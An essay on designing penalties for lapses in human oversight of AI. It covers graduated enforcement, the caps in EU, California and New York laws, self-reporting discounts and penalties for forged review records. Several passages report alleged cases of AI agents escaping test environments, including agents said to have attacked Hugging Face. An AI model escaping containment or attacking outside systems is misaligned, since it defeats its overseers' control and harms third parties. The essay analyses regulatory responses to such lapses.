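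If ignorance always reduced the penalty, managers would have a reason not to look for lapses, so a firm that missed obvious signs should pay nearly as much as one that knew. California's lawsuit over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face raises this problem. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If both accounts are true, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have known.

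### Eight steps, from a notice to personal liability

A regulator can do more than issue warnings and fines. The table lists the regulator's main options in rough order of severity, using the bank as the example.

| Step | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|
| **1. Notice** | The regulator describes the lapse in writing and asks for an explanation |
| **2. Repair plan** | The bank agrees dates for hiring officers and rereads the affected files |
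| **3. Closer inspection** | Inspectors send more planted test cases and copy the logs without warning |
| **4. Publication** | The regulator names the bank and describes the lapse |
| **5. Fine** | The bank pays more than it saved |
| **6. Limits on the AI's use** | The bank may refuse only as many loans on the AI's advice as its officers can review |
| **7. Suspension** | The bank may not use the AI system for lending until an auditor approves |
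| **8. Personal liability** | The manager responsible pays a fine, loses the right to run a lending department or faces prosecution |

How penalties rank in severity depends on the firm. A bank that depends on its reputation may fear publication of a lapse more than a fine. Publication is also harder to undo after a false finding, since the regulator can refund a fine but can't make customers forget what they read. A second auditor should therefore confirm the finding before the regulator names anyone.

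Limits on the AI's use are a particularly suitable penalty for oversight lapses. At ten minutes a file, an officer can review 42 refusals a day, so a bank with five officers could issue at most 210 refusals a day on the AI's advice. Hiring a sixth officer would raise the limit to 252. The regulator can check the limit by counting refusal letters, which is much easier than checking whether officers paid attention. The bank can still tell its officers to rush, but it gains much less because rushing no longer lets the same staff handle more applications.

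Suspension also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as applicants who have to wait longer for a loan. Personal liability avoids that, and shareholders can't absorb it as they can a fine. But it requires proof of who decided what, and it can easily fall on the wrong person. The manager who allowed only ten seconds per file should answer for the result before the officer who had to work at that speed.

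### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how to use such steps is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). It draws the steps as a pyramid because Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to settle most cases at the wide base and very few at the tip. In their example, a regulator starts with persuasion, then moves up through a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. The regulator moves up when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it reforms.

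Ostrom's penalties rise with repeated or more serious offences, while penalties in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depend mainly on how the firm responds. A bank that admits its review was nominal and starts hiring officers stays near the base, where the regulator relies on persuasion, while a bank that contests every finding and hires nobody moves up. Ayres and Braithwaite thought severe penalties at the top made persuasion at the base more effective, because a firm would know where refusing to cooperate could lead.

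Critics of graduated penalties object that regulators seldom reach the most severe one, so firms learn to ignore it. Suppose there are eight penalties, a bank never cooperates, and the regulator has an 80% chance of moving from each penalty to the next. Going from the first to the last takes seven moves, so the chance of reaching the last is 0.8⁷, or 21%. If the regulator moves up only half the time, the chance is below 1%.

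Regulators may stop escalating penalties because each step takes staff and invites a lawsuit, and because suspending a bank could harm its customers. In Australia, for example, a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne concluded in 2019 that the corporate regulator had been too ready to negotiate with banks that broke the law. It recommended that the regulator start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences.

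Firms may comply because they fear a regulator's heaviest sanctions, so rarely using those sanctions isn't necessarily a sign of failure. A better test is whether most firms that ignored a lower step faced the next one, because that makes the threat credible. Having fewer steps also makes the threat more credible. If the regulator combines the notice, repair plan and closer inspection into one step, the bank is five moves from the last step, and its chance of getting that far rises from 21% to 33%. A law could go further by making the next step automatic when a repair deadline passes, unless the regulator publishes its reasons for waiting.

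### What current laws allow

Four laws that apply to AI take quite different approaches to severity.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Rises with repetition? | Rises with severity? | Rises with firm size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | The same | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
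| **California's SB 53** | $1 million per violation | No | Yes | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Yes | Yes | No |
| **New York City's Local Law 144** | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one | Yes | Only through the number of violations | No |

The AI Act's first tier covers both a bank's duty under Article 26 to assign competent reviewers and the duties of companies that develop high-risk systems. Smaller firms face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher.

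When the European Data Protection Supervisor fines an EU institution under Article 100 of the Act, it must consider "any similar previous infringements". Article 99, which covers companies, has no such requirement, though it lets authorities consider any other aggravating factor. A national authority could therefore treat a bank's second lapse more severely than its first, but it doesn't have to.

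Penalties under California's SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to a cap, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). New York's RAISE Act adds a higher cap for later violations, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the Act's caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also limited the Act's additional duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California, so a firm's size determines whether it has those duties but not how much it pays in penalties.

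Neither state penalizes poor human review as such. A developer can incur a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, doesn't report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. If a company's framework says that people review every change its agents make, the company could face a penalty for breaking that promise, but a company that promises nothing about review would not. Kwon and Casper note that the 2025 Senate bill would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system, so federal law might not fill this gap.

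City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), the bias audit law, has by far the smallest penalties, but it counts each day of unlawful use and each failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe up to $374,000. If it also failed to notify 10,000 candidates, it could owe nearly $15 million more, which is fifteen times the cap for a single violation under California's SB 53. How a law counts violations can therefore matter more than the fine for each one. The penalty section of SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company that ignores its own framework for a year has committed one violation or hundreds.

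### Penalties so far

The clearest penalty for missing human review is still the Dutch fine of €824.99 million against Uber under data protection law. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, reports a case close to that of the hypothetical bank. The commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly, when customers asked, why it had refused them credit cards. Its algorithms had refused several customers with good credit without any human involvement, but the fine was not for the missing review. The company cooperated and improved its process, which reduced the fine considerably.

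Neither the AI Act's oversight duties for credit decisions nor the RAISE Act is in force yet. The European Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models, and it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of test environments. As of 6 December 2026, it had only asked the two companies for information and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

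California's suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties for testing dangerous models "without proper oversight". Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so a developer's liability in California is not limited to the $1 million under SB 53. These are still allegations, and they concern oversight of a test environment, which is a broader issue than whether a person reviewed a particular action.

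### Two caps and a $50 million saving

Suppose an AI company has a worldwide turnover of $30 billion. To review its internal agents' work properly, it would need 200 more engineers at $250,000 a year each. It reviews the work only nominally instead, which saves $50 million a year. Suppose also that this breaks both the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the company's own framework under SB 53, that California counts it as one violation, and that a euro is worth a dollar.

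The EU's cap is then 3% of $30 billion, or $900 million. The table shows the expected penalty if the company always pays the maximum when caught.

| Detection probability | Expected EU penalty | Expected SB 53 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | $9 million | $10,000 |
| **10%** | $90 million | $100,000 |
| **100%** | $900 million | $1 million |

The EU's maximum fine deters the company if the probability of detection is at least 5.6%, which is the $50 million saving divided by the $900 million fine. SB 53's maximum wouldn't deter the company even if California were certain to catch the lapse. At a detection probability of 10%, California would have to count 500 separate violations to cancel the saving.

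The EU's maximum fine is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because authorities don't usually impose it on a first offender. If the company expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, or $90 million, the probability of detection would have to be 56% to cancel the saving. That probability could realistically be low for internal use, which outsiders rarely see. At 1%, the fine would have to reach $5 billion, or about 17% of turnover.

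Neither calculation includes lawsuits, lost customers or damage to the company's reputation. These could easily cost more than $1 million, so SB 53 may have some effect by exposing lapses, even though its penalties are small.

### When a firm reports itself

A lower penalty for firms that report their own lapses can bring in cases that inspectors would miss. Let F be the full penalty, R the reduced penalty for a firm that reports itself, and q the chance that somebody will otherwise find the lapse. A firm that cares only about money reports when

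R < q × F

A firm that stays silent about a lapse expects to pay q × F, where q is the chance of being caught and F is the full penalty. It expects to pay less by reporting the lapse only if the discount for self-reporting is larger than 1 − q. The table assumes a full penalty of $50 million.

| Chance that somebody finds the lapse | Expected penalty if the firm stays silent | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
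| **32%** | $16 million | More than 68% |
| **20%** | $10 million | More than 80% |
| **5%** | $2.5 million | More than 95% |
| **1%** | $0.5 million | More than 99% |

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can offer a reduced penalty to firms that report their own lapses without weakening deterrence. If the reduced penalty is only slightly below the expected fine, q × F, a firm considering a lapse expects to lose almost as much as before. The regulator saves the cost of investigating firms that come forward.

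Self-reporting doesn't make up for weak detection, though. Suppose the bank gained $10 million from its lapse. At a 32% chance of discovery, the regulator could fine the bank $12 million for a lapse it reports itself, which is more than it gained but less than the $16 million it would expect to lose by staying silent. At a 5% chance, the bank reports only if the reduced penalty is below $2.5 million, so it still profits by at least $7.5 million.

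Whether a firm reports a lapse depends partly on the chance that somebody would find it after the firm had quietly stopped, which may be lower than the chance of catching it in progress. Employees can raise this chance by telling an outsider. In the earlier example of five employees who know about a lapse, legal protection raised the chance that at least one does so from 23% to 67%. With a full penalty of $50 million, this raises the most the bank would pay to come forward from $11.5 million to $33.5 million. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore lead firms as well as employees to report lapses.

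The discount for self-reporting should also be predictable. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty if a company discovers a violation itself, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. The AI Act only requires authorities to take notification into account, so a bank's lawyers can't tell it whether reporting a lapse would cut the fine by 10% or 90%.

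If each lapse a firm reported counted as an earlier finding against it, a firm that searched hard for its own lapses would move towards suspension, while a careless firm would still face only the lightest penalties. A self-reported lapse should therefore count against a firm only if the firm fails to fix it.

### Why forging a review must cost more than skipping it

A bank that doesn't want to report its lapse can also try to hide it. Suppose nominal review saves a bank $10 million, and inspectors have a 32% chance of detecting it when the records are accurate. A fine of $31.25 million makes the expected penalty $10 million, which cancels the saving. If the bank forges records to show careful reviews, the chance of detection drops to 8% and the expected penalty falls to $2.5 million. The bank can then expect to gain $7.5 million, minus the cost of the forgery.

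Let q be the chance of detection with honest records and q′ the chance with forged ones. To remove the reason to forge, the total penalty for a concealed lapse must be at least

(q ÷ q′) × F

Here that is four times $31.25 million, or $125 million, so the extra penalty for concealment has to be nearly $94 million. If better forgery reduced the chance of detection to 1%, the total would have to be $1 billion, which few banks could pay. At that point, a regulator needs to threaten something other than money. Forgery usually takes several people, and each of them may refuse or tell an inspector if they risk their own career or a criminal conviction.

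A separate penalty for forging records is also easier to apply, because forgery is easier to prove than a failure to read the files. Without honest records, a regulator may never establish which files the officers read. But a script that signs approvals at three in the morning is evidence of forgery whether or not the officers read them.

The AI Act's penalties are poorly designed to deter firms from lying to hide a lapse. A firm that gives national authorities false or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, while the lapse it may be hiding carries a maximum of 3%. Even if an authority could impose both maximum fines, the total would be only a third higher than the fine for the lapse alone. This increase removes the incentive to lie only if lying reduces the chance of detection by a quarter or less. For developers of general-purpose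 models, the maximum is 3% both for misleading the Commission and for breaking the rules. SB 53 likewise has one cap for prohibited statements and every other violation.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the lawsuit, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Withholding information is not always concealment, because a company may have valid reasons to redact, such as security or its customers' privacy. The heavier penalty should apply to forged or destroyed records, false statements, and refusals that continue after a court has rejected the company's reasons.

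### Three lapses at the bank

This example covers three possible lapses at the bank the auditor visited, where an AI system recommends 12,000 refusals a year. As before, one in twenty of these recommendations is wrong, and proper review catches 80% of the errors. Officers with ten seconds per file catch perhaps 10%.

| | Lost log | Ten seconds a case | Forged approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | A server failure erased the review records | Managers set a target that left officers ten seconds per file | A manager's script signed for officers who never opened the files |
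| **Refusals affected** | 96 in two days | 12,000 in a year | 3,000 in three months |
| **Additional wrong refusals** | Probably none | About 420 | About 120 |
| **Did the bank know?** | Only afterwards | Yes | The manager did, and hid it |
| **How it came to light** | The bank reported it within a week | An auditor found it | An employee reported it |
| **Response** | Notice and a recheck of the files | Repair plan, closer inspection, publication, fine and a limit on refusals | The same, plus a separate penalty for forgery, suspension, and personal liability for the manager |

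A lost log could conceal two days without any review, so the regulator should have someone recheck the 96 files. About one refusal should be wrong if the officers reviewed the files properly, compared with about five if nobody did. The chance of finding four or more wrong refusals is about 2% with proper review and 71% with none. If the recheck finds one, the regulator can close the matter once the bank has a backup server. Finding six would start to suggest that the bank lost the log deliberately to hide the missing reviews.

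The ten-second reviews are much worse, even if this is the first finding against the bank, because the managers knew and the lapse lasted a year. By cutting each review from ten minutes to ten seconds, the bank saved roughly 1,970 hours, or about $112,000 in salaries. With a 32% chance of detection, a fine of about $350,000 would cancel that saving. The fine would not help the 420 people who would otherwise have got their loans, so the bank should also reopen all the files and make offers to those it wrongly refused.

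The forged approvals lasted three months, so they harmed fewer people and saved the bank only about $29,000. But if forging reduced the detection probability to 8%, the fine needed to cancel that saving is about $357,000, almost the same as for the whole year of rushed reviews. A fine based only on the bank's savings would therefore hardly distinguish the two lapses.

Forgery is worse than the ten-second reviews because, after one manager has forged 3,000 approvals, an auditor can't trust the bank's other approvals either, including those from earlier years. Suspending the AI system until somebody outside the bank controls the records is proportionate to that problem, but it would make little sense for the lost log. The ten-second reviews do call for more repair, since the bank has four times as many files to reopen and more people to compensate, so someone who cares mainly about applicants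 could reasonably object that they deserve the heavier sanction.

### When to skip the lower steps

A bank can often correct a wrong refusal by reopening the file, although the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. No repair plan can help a patient who died from the wrong dose. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made a related criticism of the pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that climbing it step by step may be wrong for potentially catastrophic risks.

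Fines alone can't solve this problem. SB 53 is meant to reduce the risk of disasters that could cause over $1 billion in damage, but it caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. Its penalty section provides for a civil action after a violation, but not for an order to stop using a model.

Limits and suspensions can also protect against harm before anyone has decided who was to blame. Suppose a power company lets an AI system switch parts of the grid, and an inspector suspects that the operators no longer check its commands. If the suspicion is right, each week carries a 2% chance of a blackout that would cause $50 million in damage, an expected loss of $1 million. Returning to manual switching for a week costs $200,000, so the pause is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 20% chance of being right.

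That is far too little certainty to justify a heavy fine or a ban on a manager. The regulator can pause the system on reasonable suspicion, then follow the normal order for any punishment. If the operators were checking the commands after all, the company has lost a week's savings and can restart the system.

Some lapses deserve a severe penalty even the first time. If a firm's managers knew that a mistake could black out a hospital and still told operators to approve everything, there is little reason for leniency, because the lapse was deliberate and the regulator may not get a second chance to deter them. A careless first lapse that could have caused grave harm is harder to judge. Luck often determines whether such a lapse hurts anyone, so the penalty should depend mainly on the risk the firm took. Otherwise the regulator would penalize only the unlucky firms and let most others that took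 the same risk off with a warning.

Regulators could misuse the power to pause a system, and a rival might try to trigger a pause with a false complaint. An independent panel or a court should therefore review each pause within days, and the pause should end automatically unless the regulator produces evidence. Manual operation also has to be safe during a pause. If the grid company dismissed its experienced operators two years ago, switching the AI off could be more dangerous than leaving it on, and the regulator may first have to bring in qualified people to check the AI's commands.
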